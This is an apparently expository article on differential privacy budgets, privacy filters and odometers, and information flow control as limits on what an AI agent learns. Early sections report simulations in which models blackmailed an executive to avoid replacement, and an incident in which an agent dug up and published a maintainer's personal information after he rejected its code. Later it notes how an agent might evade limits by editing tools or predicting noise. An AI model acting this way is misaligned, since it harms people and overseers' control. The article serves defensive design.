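# Differential privacy budgets and information flow control as limits on what an AI agent can learn

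## The problem of limiting what an agent learns

Differential privacy and information flow control are techniques from computer science that limit how much an observer can learn about confidential data. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that people who see them can learn little about any one person. Information flow control attaches tags to data and restricts where the tagged data may go. Researchers developed both long before language models could operate software. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, calls tools (functions such as a database search or a command to send email) and reads the results. As companies give agents access to their records and correspondence, the older techniques could also be used to limit, or at least record, what the agent itself learns.

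Suppose a company runs an agent for its customer service department. The agent can query a database of one million customers, read the department's email, and keep notes between sessions. On Monday a manager asks it why complaints rose in one region. On Thursday the manager asks it to draft replies to ten of the people who complained. Each job requires only a small fraction of what the agent could read. The agent's informational holdings are everything it has taken in and can still use. Some of this information may be in the text the model is working from, some in the stored notes, and some in the model's weights, the numbers that training set before the agent started work.

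### Why a list of permissions is not enough

Someone who wants to limit an agent's power will usually start with its permissions, for instance by blocking email to outside addresses. But an agent that knows more can do much more with the same permission. *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of simulations Anthropic published in 2025, put models in charge of email at a fictional company. With full access to the company's messages, a model could learn that an executive was having an affair and that the company was about to replace the model. In the version where the model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of 100 runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The model could send email from the start, but it could make the threat only after reading about the affair. An agent in a real office could gain power in the same way, though these rates are no guide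 to how often blackmail would happen there, because the researchers designed the scenario to make it look like the only way out.

Anthropic has since changed how it trains its models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour largely to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma reduced the rate to around zero, and heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that, by the company's account, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received a perfect score on this test. This is real progress in what the models do with compromising information, but they can still read it. Good behaviour on one test also may not extend very far. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate was near zero after training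 on similar scenarios, misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Limiting what a model learns is attractive partly because it does not depend on judging the model's character correctly.

Real incidents, as well as simulations, support the concern. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes how a volunteer named Shambaugh closed an agent's contribution to a software project. By his account, the agent then searched the internet for his personal information and used it in a published attack on him. Information can also give an agent direct access to systems. SecurityWeek reported that a model found a password on an outside organisation's system that gave it administrator-level control.

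So it would help to know what an agent has learned, but its permissions are a poor guide. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a permission as a rule that allows a specific operation. The customer service agent has permission to query a million records, and that permission is the same whether it has read forty of them or all of them. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in language model agents, also notes that agents often hold wider permissions than any single task requires.

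An agent can also learn more than its permissions suggest by combining facts. Suppose an email mentions that Mrs Okafor moved to a small town in March, and a database query shows that the only account opened in that town in March is three months in arrears. The agent was permitted to see both results, but together they let it infer that Mrs Okafor is probably behind on her payments, which neither source stated. Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage and judge it the risk that step-by-step controls address least.

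If the company withdraws the agent's access to the database on Friday, it blocks future queries, but the notes from Monday remain. More generally, Zhou and Zhang argue that after revocation, information a workflow has already stored needs separate controls on its later use and release.

### The agent loop

The steps an agent takes as it works show where a limit could act. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe the standard design, which they call the agent loop, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. For the customer service agent, the loop runs as follows.

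1. An ordinary program assembles the context, meaning the text the model receives when it produces its next output. At the start this holds the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the manager's request.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a database query for complaints from one region.
3. The program decides whether to run the call, and runs it. The model only asks.
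4. The program appends the result to the conversation history.
5. The program passes the whole history, now longer, back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

In the basic version of this loop, everything stays in the history throughout a task. If the agent fetches a customer's home address for the first of its ten replies, the address is still in the context while the model writes the tenth. Memory can also carry information across tasks. The agent calls a tool that saves a note, and in a later session another tool call, or the program itself, puts the note back into the context. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that data written to memory in one session can surface in a different user's session.

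Between steps 3 and 4, the program holds a result that the model has not yet received, so a limit placed there does not depend on the model's cooperation. The program could shorten the result, add noise to it, block it, or keep it out of the context. Costa and colleagues describe a version of the last option, in which the program stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can then tell the email tool to send "the contents of variable 7" to the manager without reading them.

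This technique works only when the right action is the same whatever the hidden data contain. A model can forward a report without reading it, but to complete the tasks due today on someone's to-do list, it has to read the list, because its next tool call depends on the contents. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from tasks of the second kind, so the interesting question is usually how much of the data to let the model read.

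### What enters and what leaves

The company can limit what enters the agent by controlling tool results before they reach the context, and limit what leaves by controlling actions such as sending an email, posting to a website or passing a file to another company's service. It could use either limit without the other. The agent could read all million records without breaking a rule that a customer's details may go only to that customer. If the database tool could return only regional totals, the agent could publish everything it got from the database and still expose few individuals.

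Some security systems for agents restrict the private data supplied to a conversation, while others let the data in and then control its release. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes AirGapAgent, which is of the first kind, and many systems of the second. Besides protecting secrets, keeping text out of the context helps guard against prompt injection, an attack in which outside text carries planted instructions meant to take over the agent. The variables in Costa and colleagues' design serve partly to keep such text away from the model.

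The blackmail simulation shows a serious gap in exit limits for someone worried about the agent's power. The model sent its threat to the executive, who already knew about his own affair, so the message revealed the secret to no one new. A rule against disclosing confidential information to unauthorised people would have allowed the message, because the harm came from what the agent knew and from the executive learning that it knew. Only a limit on entry, or a rule against threats, could have stopped it.

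The agent's notes are both an output of one session and an input to the next. If a company checks outgoing email but not the notes, they can carry what the agent read on Monday into a session on Thursday.

### Measuring what an answer gives away

Limiting how much information enters an agent requires a way to measure it. Researchers in quantitative information flow, the field that measures leaks, start from an observer's chance of guessing a secret. Counting words or records would not work, because a thousand rows of order numbers may reveal nothing about the customers, while a single "yes" can reveal whether one of them is bankrupt.

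The channel is the basic object in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues. It is a table with one row for each possible value of the secret and one column for each possible output. Each cell gives the probability of that output if the secret has that value, so every row adds up to 1. The observer starts with a prior, which is the probability of each value of the secret before seeing any output. After seeing an output, the observer updates the prior to a posterior, which is the probability of each value given that output.

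Suppose the company gives every customer a credit grade from 1 to 8, and all eight are equally common. For a particular customer, the agent's prior is 1/8 on each grade, so its best guess is right one time in eight. The agent then learns from a tool whether the customer's grade is above 4. Either answer rules out four grades and leaves a probability of 1/4 on each of the others, so the agent's best guess is now right one time in four.

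Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm, to base 2, of the factor by which the chance of a correct first guess has gone up:

leakage = log₂ (chance after ÷ chance before) = log₂ (1/4 ÷ 1/8) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

The same arithmetic appears in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018) for a password of *n* binary digits (eight grades correspond to three digits). Revealing the first digit doubles the chance of guessing the whole password, however long it is.

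When outputs are random, the "chance after" is an average over all the outputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Alvim and colleagues work through a small table of this kind:

| Secret | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

If the three secrets are equally likely, an observer's best guess is right 1/3 of the time before any output. Output 1 turns up half the time and makes A the best guess, with probability 2/3. Outputs 2 and 3 each make B the best guess, with probability 3/5. Output 4 can only come from B, so it reveals the secret. Weighting these probabilities by how often each output occurs gives an overall chance of 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3 of guessing correctly. The chance has doubled, so the leakage is again one bit, even though the observer learns the secret for certain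 one time in twelve. A leakage figure describes the channel as a whole and is a limited guide to what an observer learns on a particular occasion.

Earlier work measured leakage with Shannon's mutual information, which is roughly how much uncertainty an observation removes on average. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) describes the objection that led the field to consider an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try instead. Suppose a system reveals an entire 64-bit cryptographic key one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. Mutual information puts the leak at 8 bits, which seems tolerable, but an attacker who had practically no chance of guessing the key now succeeds one time in eight. Min-entropy leakage is about 61 bits, which reflects the risk to the key's owner much better.

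Leakage depends on what the observer believed beforehand, and nobody can write down what a language model "believes" about a given customer after training on a large part of the internet and reading last week's notes. Capacity, the largest leakage a channel allows under any prior, avoids this problem. An agent also chooses each question after reading the previous answer. Mestel extends the definitions to such interactive channels, where the output depends on the observer's choices as well as on the secret. He shows that choosing at random does not increase the maximum leakage, so an analyst can look for the single most revealing plan of questions and treat that as the worst case.

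### Three approaches and the observer they assume

Zero leakage would mean that the agent learned nothing about the secret, and in most cases that would make the agent useless. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a statistical database, which has to reveal something derived from its entries to be worth querying. The practical approaches therefore ration or track information.

One way to limit what an agent learns is to set a privacy budget. The database tool adds noise to every count or average it returns, and an accounting program assigns each answer a privacy loss, written ε (epsilon), which bounds how much any one customer's record can affect what the agent sees. The program adds up these losses, and the tool stops answering when the total reaches a ceiling.

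Another approach is to track labels. Every piece of data carries a label, such as "customer records, staff only", and anything computed from it inherits that label. If the agent reads a complaint and writes a note about it, the note carries the complaint's label into the next session. Rules then determine how data with a given label may be used and where it may go.

The remaining approach restricts the size of answers. Instead of a customer's whole file, the agent gets a yes or no, or one choice from a short fixed list. A yes-or-no answer can at most double the agent's chance of guessing a secret in the file on its first try, whatever the file contains and however the agent phrases the question.

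The people who designed these methods had in mind an observer outside the system, such as an analyst studying published statistics or an attacker watching what a program does. Much recent work on agents is also about outside observers. In their threat model, Costa and colleagues treat the language model and its instructions as trusted. The adversary is an outsider who tampers with data the tools fetch and watches the effects of some tool calls. The model may read confidential material as long as none of it leaks. Lahjouji and Colaco do list an over-permissioned agent, but only as one of several possible adversaries.

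Here the agent is the observer. The same mathematics applies, because output probabilities don't depend on whether a person or a program reads the output, but the engineering changes considerably. The protected boundary moves from around the whole system to between the tools and the context, so whatever enforces the limit has to sit where the agent cannot alter it. Otherwise the agent could get around the limit by editing the database tool or opening a second route to the same records. The company also needs the agent to learn some things to do its work, whereas a designer defending against an eavesdropper loses nothing by keeping the eavesdropper ignorant.

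An agent's reading is easier to track than a human analyst's, because the program that runs the agent's loop handles all the text that reaches the model and can keep a complete copy. Nobody has such a record for a human. The copy does not include what the model could infer from the text or what it already knew from training.

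## How a privacy budget is defined and spent

To deduct each answer from the agent's privacy budget, the database tool must measure how much the answer reveals. Differential privacy measures this by comparing two databases that are almost the same. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) calls two databases neighbouring if they differ in at most one entry. For the customer service agent, one might be the real database of a million customers, and the other the same database with Mrs Okafor's record changed from "three months in arrears" to "paid up". If the agent would see nearly the same answers either way, it can learn very little about her record from them.

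### The definition

A mechanism is a procedure that takes a database and returns an answer, usually with some randomness. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring databases x and x′ and every set S of possible answers,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is zero, no answer can be more than e^ε times as likely with one database as with its neighbour, where e is about 2.718. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.105, so one person's record changes the chance of any answer by at most about 10.5%. The privacy loss of an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its chances under the two databases, and ε is the upper limit on that loss.

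The δ term allows for rare failures. A tool that returns a customer's full record one time in a million and a blank otherwise satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶, even though the agent learns everything in the record when the tool returns it. For this reason, as Rogers and colleagues note, practitioners usually set δ much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the database. With a million customers, that means well under one in a million. The examples below use 10⁻⁶ to keep the arithmetic simple.

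### One noisy count

The amount of noise an answer needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the most the true answer can change when one record changes. A count of customers who meet some condition has a sensitivity of 1. The Laplace mechanism adds noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε.

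Suppose the agent asks how many customers in a region of 50,000 are at least three months in arrears. The true count is 412, and the tool spends ε = 0.1 on the answer, so the noise has a scale of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. The error will be less than 7 half the time and less than 30 in 95% of cases. This time the noise is +7, so the agent reads "419".

The chance of each answer is proportional to e^(−distance ÷ 10), where distance is how far the answer is from the true count. If Mrs Okafor is one of the 412, the answer is 7 away. If her record were changed to "paid up", the true count would be 411 and the same answer would be 8 away. The ratio of the two chances is e^(−0.7) ÷ e^(−0.8) = e^0.1, or about 1.105. Other answers give ratios between e^(−0.1) and e^0.1, because her record can change the true count by at most 1.

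An error of up to 30 matters little to a manager comparing regions with hundreds of cases each. If the agent asks how many people at Mrs Okafor's address are in arrears, the true answer is 0 or 1 and the noise is just as large, so the reply is almost useless.

Some questions need more noise. One customer could have made hundreds of complaints, so if the agent asks for the total number, the tool has to cap each customer's contribution, for example at 20 complaints. The sensitivity is then 20, and at ε = 0.1 the noise has a scale of 200.

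### What ε does to a suspicion

Bayes' rule turns these ratios into beliefs. The odds after seeing an answer are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two chances, so with δ = 0 an answer can raise or lower the odds by at most a factor of e^ε. If the agent starts with probability p that Mrs Okafor is in arrears, the probability afterwards is at most

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ε) × (1 − p) ÷ p),

which is, in slightly different notation, the formula in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019). It gives these ceilings:

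| ε | Largest change in the odds | A 1% suspicion can rise to | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | × 20 | 17% | 95% |
| 5 | × 148 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | × 22,026 | 99.6% | 99.995% |

Because ε is an exponent, raising the budget from 1 to 10 loosens the limit on what the agent can learn by far more than a factor of ten. If the agent starts with no reason to suspect something about a person, it still knows little at ε = 1, but the definition allows it to become almost certain at ε = 10.

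These ceilings depend on each person's record being independent of everyone else's. According to *Prior-itizing Privacy* (2023), differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on the change in odds exactly when that condition holds. Customers' records are often related, however. If most of a town worked at a factory that has just closed, a count of arrears in the town reveals a good deal about Mrs Okafor, even if the tool leaves her record out.

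No choice of noise would fix this, because a mechanism that provides any nontrivial information about the data cannot satisfy a before-and-after limit for every possible pattern of data, as Kasiviswanathan and Smith explain in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008). They instead compare what the observer concludes from the real database with what it would have concluded if one person's data had not been used. Differential privacy keeps those two conclusions close however the records are related. So ε limits what the agent learns from the use of Mrs Okafor's record, but not what it can work out about her from other people's records.

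*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) uses the same comparison and allows the observer to have any prior beliefs about the data and to know every detail of the mechanism except the random numbers that produced the noise. The company can therefore let the agent read the database tool's source code, but it must keep the agent from reading or predicting the random numbers, because the agent could then subtract 7 from 419 and recover the exact count. An agent that can run commands on the same machine as the tool might be able to read or predict those numbers.

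### Why better reasoning does not raise the loss

The post-processing theorem implies that even a more capable agent cannot increase the privacy loss from a noisy answer by analyzing it further. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is any procedure that runs M and processes its answer without going back to the data.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the agent writes "arrears look high" in its notes whenever the count comes out above 415. The chance that it writes the note equals the chance that the count is above 415, and the definition already limits how much Mrs Okafor's record can change that chance. More elaborate reasoning is a more elaborate rule of the same type, and any randomness in a language model's output amounts to choosing among such rules at random. The theorem covers summaries, saved notes and messages to other agents, as long as their only information about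 the customers comes from answers already counted against the privacy budget.

Rogers and colleagues use a theorem by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath that makes ε more concrete. When any mechanism with privacy loss ε and δ = 0 runs on one of two neighbouring databases, an observer trying to work out which one was used learns no more from the output than from one flip of a biased coin that gives the right answer with probability e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε). At ε = 1 the coin is right 73% of the time, and a more intelligent observer cannot raise that figure.

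A more capable agent can still end up knowing more, because it may start from a better guess or choose more revealing questions. The table shows that at ε = 3, an initial suspicion of 1% can rise to at most 17%, while one of 50% can rise to as much as 95%. And if the agent reads an email in which Mrs Okafor mentions her debts, it has gone back to the data in a way that the budget does not cover.

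### Adding up many answers

An agent working on a real task will ask more than one question, and the privacy loss accumulates. The simplest way to total it is basic composition, which adds up the ε values and, separately, the δ values. Ten counts at ε = 0.1 each use at most ε = 1 of the budget. This holds even if the agent chooses each question after reading the previous answers.

Addition assumes that every answer is as damaging as possible and that all of them point the same way. In practice some answers make it look as if Mrs Okafor is in arrears and others make it look as if she is not, so the losses partly cancel. The running total behaves like a random walk with a slight upward drift. The drift grows in proportion to the number of answers, k, but the spread around it grows only with the square root of k. Advanced composition makes use of this. For k answers that each have privacy loss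 ε and no δ of their own, the total is at most

ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)),

except for a failure probability of δ.

If the agent makes 10,000 queries at ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total ε of 100, which is too large to be a meaningful limit on belief. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the two terms of the advanced composition formula are 0.01 × 0.01005 × 10,000 ≈ 1.0 and 0.01 × √(20,000 × 13.8) ≈ 5.26, for a total of about 6.3. Lowering δ to 10⁻⁹ raises the total only to about 7.4.

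A total of 6.3 is much better than 100, but it is still not strict, because it would allow a 1% suspicion to rise to about 84%. Advanced composition helps only when there are many small queries. At ε = 0.01, it starts to beat plain addition after about 28 queries. For ten queries at ε = 0.1, the advanced formula gives a total of almost 1.8, compared with 1 from addition.

How the agent divides its budget also matters. If it asks for the same count 10,000 times at ε = 0.01, each answer has noise of scale 100, but their average has a standard deviation of only about 1.4. A single answer at ε = 1 would be just as accurate. An agent that knows what it needs can do better by asking once with a larger ε.

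### An agent that decides its spending as it goes

These formulas require someone to fix the number of questions, and the ε and δ for each, before the agent asks the first one, a caveat that Rogers and colleagues say is generally overlooked. The agent may still choose what to ask as it goes. But agents do not work with a fixed number of questions and preset parameters. The customer service agent, for example, might use little of its budget on each complaint count until one looks odd, then use much more to examine that one. It cannot know in advance how many counts it will check first.

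Rogers and colleagues give the example of a program that keeps asking for noisy counts until one exceeds a threshold. It could run for any length of time, so no useful ε describes it before it starts. They prove that basic composition still gives a valid total if the actual number of queries is put into the formula after the program stops, but doing the same with advanced composition can give a total that is too low.

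But the agent can choose when to stop. If the number of queries is fixed, the random walk will probably finish close to its expected position. Over a long enough walk, though, it will probably be unusually far out at some moment, and an agent that tracks its own progress can stop then. Rogers and colleagues construct an adversary that updates a tally of the privacy loss after each answer and quits as soon as the tally passes a chosen boundary. They show that the tally passes the boundary too often for the usual formula to be a valid running bound.

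### Privacy filters

Rogers and colleagues propose two tools for this situation. A privacy filter enforces a budget set in advance, and a privacy odometer reports the privacy loss so far without capping it. A database tool with a filter would handle each query as follows.

1. The agent proposes a query and an amount to spend on it, which may depend on everything it has read so far.
2. The tool checks that the query really has the stated ε and δ.
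3. The filter works out what the total would be if this query ran and the agent then stopped.
4. If that total is over the budget, the tool refuses without touching the data.
5. Otherwise the tool runs the query, records the amount spent and returns the noisy answer.

Step 2 matters because an agent could understate the privacy loss of a query. Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, point out that the implementation has to be able to verify the stated loss, for instance by attaching verified values to each mechanism. They also note that after a refusal, the tool can let the agent try a query with a smaller privacy loss instead of shutting down. The refusal reveals nothing new about the customers, because the filter computes it from the privacy-loss amounts, which the agent chose using answers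 it already had.

The simplest filter adds up the ε values and rejects any query that would take the sum past the budget. Rogers and colleagues also built a filter based on advanced composition, but it has large constants. It would need a budget of about 8.6 to allow 10,000 queries.

Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed that penalty. Their filter tracks the sum of the squares of the ε values, V = ε₁² + ε₂² + …, instead of the number of queries. For queries with no δ of their own, it allows the next one as long as

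√(2 ln(1/δ) × V) + V/2 ≤ the budget,

where V includes the proposed query. For the 10,000 queries V is 1 and the left side is about 5.76. That is lower than 6.3 because Whitehouse and colleagues compare their filter with a newer, tighter version of advanced composition. For a plan fixed in advance, the newer version also gives 5.76. The agent can therefore choose its spending freely at practically no extra cost, provided that the company sets the overall budget first.

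Suppose the company sets a budget of ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁶. The filter of Whitehouse and colleagues then allows V to reach about 0.0349. The agent makes 200 exploratory counts at ε = 0.01, which brings V to 0.02. One of them looks strange, so the agent makes a more accurate count at ε = 0.1, and V rises to 0.03. That leaves room for 49 more counts at ε = 0.01. Under plain addition, all these counts would total 2.59, well over the budget. However, plain addition allows more queries when each uses a larger ε. It would allow ten counts at ε = 0.1, while the filter would allow only three.

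An agent may also run several analyses at once and use an answer from one to choose its next question in another. Haney and colleagues prove that filters and odometers that are valid for single-answer queries remain valid when an analyst interleaves queries this way. The proof covers several standard measures of privacy loss, including (ε, δ). All the analyses must go through the same filter, which is harder to arrange when an agent works under several identities or across many sessions.

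### Privacy odometers

A company that doesn't want to cut the agent off in the middle of a task, or doesn't know what budget would be reasonable, can use a privacy odometer. After each query, the odometer gives an upper bound on the privacy loss so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these bounds are correct, so the guarantee holds even if the agent chooses when to stop.

An odometer's readings must all be correct at once, so they have to be a little more cautious. Rogers and colleagues prove that in some settings no odometer can match the best filters, although the gap disappears when δ is as small as it usually is in practice. Whitehouse and colleagues offer three improved odometers and show that none is best everywhere. One is very tight near a total chosen in advance but poor elsewhere. Another, the mixture odometer, gives up some accuracy at any one point to stay reasonably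 accurate over a wide range. With suitable tuning, it would read about 6.2 after the 10,000 queries, compared with 5.76 for the filter.

Recording the loss instead of capping it makes only a small numerical difference, but it gives a weaker kind of assurance. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) explains that a filter guarantees differential privacy at a level known beforehand, whereas an odometer does not. An odometer's reading is also harder to interpret. A company with an odometer could tell Mrs Okafor how much the agent may have learned from her record, but could not have promised her a limit before the agent started.

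Odometers can also need stronger assumptions about the queries. The ones that Whitehouse and colleagues designed require each query's privacy loss to stay under its ε except with probability δ, which is stricter than (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Counts with Laplace noise meet this condition. For some other mechanisms, converting an (ε, δ)-differential privacy guarantee to this condition doubles ε.

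### When exact accounting fails

The filters described so far reduce each query to one or two numbers, but two mechanisms with the same ε can have very different chances of a large loss. Newer accounting methods keep the full distribution of possible losses for each query and combine the distributions numerically. When someone has fixed in advance how much privacy loss each query can cause, this gives exact totals, and the company can run more queries on the same budget.

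The natural filter is the obvious way to build a filter from these methods. It combines the exact distributions of all the queries so far with that of the proposed query, and allows that query if the result is within the budget. In 2026, Regehr, Hu and colleagues (*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*) and Tran, Koskela and colleagues (*f-Differential Privacy Filters*) independently proved that the natural filter does not always enforce its budget.

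The failure occurs because the agent can choose between queries that reveal information in different ways. Suppose that after its first query the agent can run either A or B. Query A always shifts the odds a little, while B usually returns a blank but occasionally reveals the whole record. Which one helps more depends on what the agent already suspects. The natural filter checks the first query followed by A, and the first query followed by B, and may find that both sequences fit the budget. But an agent that chooses between A and B based on the first answer can still distinguish neighbouring databases better than the budget allows.

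Regehr and colleagues show that the natural filter is safe for every budget if, for any two possible sequences of queries, one is at least as revealing as the other in every respect. They also show that this condition is necessary, apart from some degenerate mechanisms. Queries that add Gaussian noise meet the condition if the tool describes them by a single Gaussian parameter. Queries that the tool describes only by an ε meet it in sequences of two, but with three or more, the natural filter fails to enforce some budgets. With (ε, δ) queries, it can fail even for (ε, δ) budgets. Tran and colleagues found failures among the mechanisms most widely used to train machine learning models privately, which add Gaussian noise to calculations on random samples of the data.

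Regehr and colleagues prove that for symmetric mechanisms, a class that includes many of the usual ones, the real ε and δ exceed the intended ones by at most a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of queries and 1/δ. They do not know whether the true factor is that large. The result makes a catastrophic failure unlikely, but a company that promised its customers a particular ε could still break that promise.

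Regehr and colleagues also describe a fix, called a residue filter. After each query, the program replaces the remaining budget with a smaller one, chosen so that it and the query together never exceed the old budget. The agent therefore gains nothing by switching between plans. For small queries and large budgets, their Gaussian version allows on average about 57% more queries than the earlier Gaussian filter, and asymptotically as many as if someone had planned the whole sequence in advance.

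None of this affects the filter that adds up ε values or the one from Whitehouse and colleagues. Both allow somewhat fewer queries than a tighter filter would, but an auditor could recompute either total from a log of the amounts spent. For an agent that mostly asks for counts, being able to check the total probably matters more than the extra queries.

### Charging for what the answers actually revealed

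The filters above deduct the privacy loss of the worst answer a mechanism could have given, but the actual answer is often less revealing. A filter that used the actual answers might save some of the budget by deducting only the loss that occurred.

Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) show in *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* how this can go wrong. Suppose a filter adds up the actual losses and allows another query whenever the chance that it will exceed the budget is at most δ. An agent then uses the tool that returns a customer's full record one time in a million and a blank otherwise. A blank reveals nothing, so it uses none of the budget, and the next query again has only a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it. The filter therefore never refuses, and an agent that keeps asking is certain to get the record eventually. A program could make a million queries overnight, far more than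 a person would have the patience for.

Their own filter avoids the problem by deciding whether to accept another request without using the answer it is about to release. It also sets a maximum number of rounds and divides δ among them. They prove that, with these changes, the whole interaction is (ε, δ)-differentially private for any sequence of mechanisms.

A later paper, *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026), compares filters and odometers that use different amounts of information. Some use only the rules set before the first query, some also use the record of which mechanisms the agent chose, and some use the answers as well. Each additional level of information can bring an arbitrarily large gain in some cases. In one example, an odometer without access to the answers overstates the loss by an amount that grows with the square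 root of the number of queries, while the error of one with access stays bounded. Taylor and colleagues designed these cases to separate the levels, so the gain may be much smaller for ordinary queries.

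## What a privacy budget leaves unlimited

Filters and odometers track how much any one customer's record can affect what the agent sees. An agent can stay within the budget for every customer and still learn a great deal, because small amounts of information about a million people add up. The budget also gives little protection to secrets that are not about one person, such as a plan to close an office.

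### A ceiling on the total

Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, worked out how much an answer with privacy loss ε can reveal about an entire database. They measure this as min-entropy leakage, where the secret to be guessed is everyone's record at once. If there are u people and each record can take v possible values, the leakage in bits is at most

u × log₂(v × e^ε ÷ (v − 1 + e^ε)),

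whatever the observer believed beforehand.

Suppose each record holds a single fact, whether the customer is in arrears, so v = 2. At ε = 1 the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.55 bits for one customer and about 548,000 bits for a million customers, whose whole database contains only a million bits. Even at ε = 0.1, the bound for a million customers is about 70,000 bits.

An agent that learned 548,000 bits would still have no realistic chance of guessing the whole database correctly. If each customer were equally likely to be in arrears or not, the agent would guess about 500,000 records correctly beforehand and about 731,000 afterwards, though it would still be unsure of each one.

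The proof, which is clearest in a companion paper, *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (2011), is easy to follow with two customers and ε = 1. There are four possible databases. After reading the answer, the agent names the one it thinks is real, and it is right with probability m. (Most of the work in the proof goes into showing that m can be treated as the same for all four.) Differential privacy means that changing one record can reduce the chance of any output by at most a factor of e. So the agent must name each of the two databases that differ from the real one in one record with probability at least m/e, and the database that differs in both with probability at least m/e². The four probabilities add up to 1, which gives

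m ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + 2/e + 1/e²) ≈ 0.534.

Before the answer the chance was 1/4, so it has grown by a factor of at most 2.14, or 1.10 bits, which is twice the figure for one customer. With more customers the sum has more terms, but it always simplifies to the formula above.

The bound is tight, because Alvim and colleagues can construct a mechanism that reaches it for any u, v and ε. But that mechanism has as many possible outputs as possible databases. If the tool can give only a few different answers, the maximum leakage is much lower. For a yes-or-no answer about yes-or-no records, it approaches 1 bit as the number of people grows, while the general bound keeps rising. A count of a million customers has 1,000,001 possible values, so it can leak at most about 20 bits even without noise.

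An auditor who uses the privacy budget as a record of what an agent has learned would also need to know the size of each answer. A log entry of ε = 1 could stand for one noisy count, which reveals at most 20 bits, or for a table of a million noisy records, which could reveal 548,000 bits.

Low leakage in bits does not guarantee a low ε either. Alvim and colleagues point out that leakage is an average over outputs, so a tool that very occasionally reveals whether someone is in arrears can have almost no leakage and still fail to satisfy differential privacy for any ε, unless the company allows a nonzero δ.

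### A survey in which every answer is doubtful

The mechanism that reaches the bound is randomised response, a survey technique that Warner introduced in 1965 for embarrassing questions. For each customer in the database, the tool has a 73.1% chance of reporting truthfully whether they are in arrears and a 26.9% chance of reporting the opposite. The first probability is e times the second, so ε = 1. The agent receives all million reports, with the customers' names attached.

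Suppose 100,000 of the customers are in arrears. About 73,000 of them will show up as "yes", but so will about 242,000 of the others, so most "yes" reports are false. If Mrs Okafor's report is "yes", the agent's estimate that she is in arrears rises from 10% to 23%, and if it is "no", the estimate falls to 4%.

The agent can still estimate the overall share of customers in arrears very accurately. If nobody were in arrears, it would expect 268,941 "yes" reports. Each customer in arrears raises the expected number by 0.462, the difference between 73.1% and 26.9%. To estimate how many customers are in arrears, the agent therefore subtracts 268,941 from the number of "yes" reports and divides by 0.462. The random flips typically change the number of "yes" reports by about 443. Dividing this by 0.462 gives a standard error of about 960 customers, or about 0.1 percentage points.

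The agent can make the same estimate for any group of customers it can pick out by name, address or anything else it knows about them. For a group of 10,000 people, the standard error is about 1 percentage point. The agent can choose the groups after seeing the reports, and by the post-processing theorem the extra calculations add nothing to the privacy loss.

A single count with Laplace noise at ε = 1 would give the overall number far more accurately, to within a customer or two, but it would answer only that question. Most of the 548,000 bits are weak evidence about individuals, and an agent with enough computing time can combine that evidence in ways nobody planned. Neither ε nor the number of bits measures how useful any of this information would be to the agent.

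### Why a useful database always allows new inferences

No useful database can guarantee that the agent will learn nothing about Mrs Okafor from it that the agent couldn't have learned without it. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed this guarantee, which is stricter than a privacy budget, as a goal in 1977. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, showed that it was unattainable and proposed differential privacy as an alternative.

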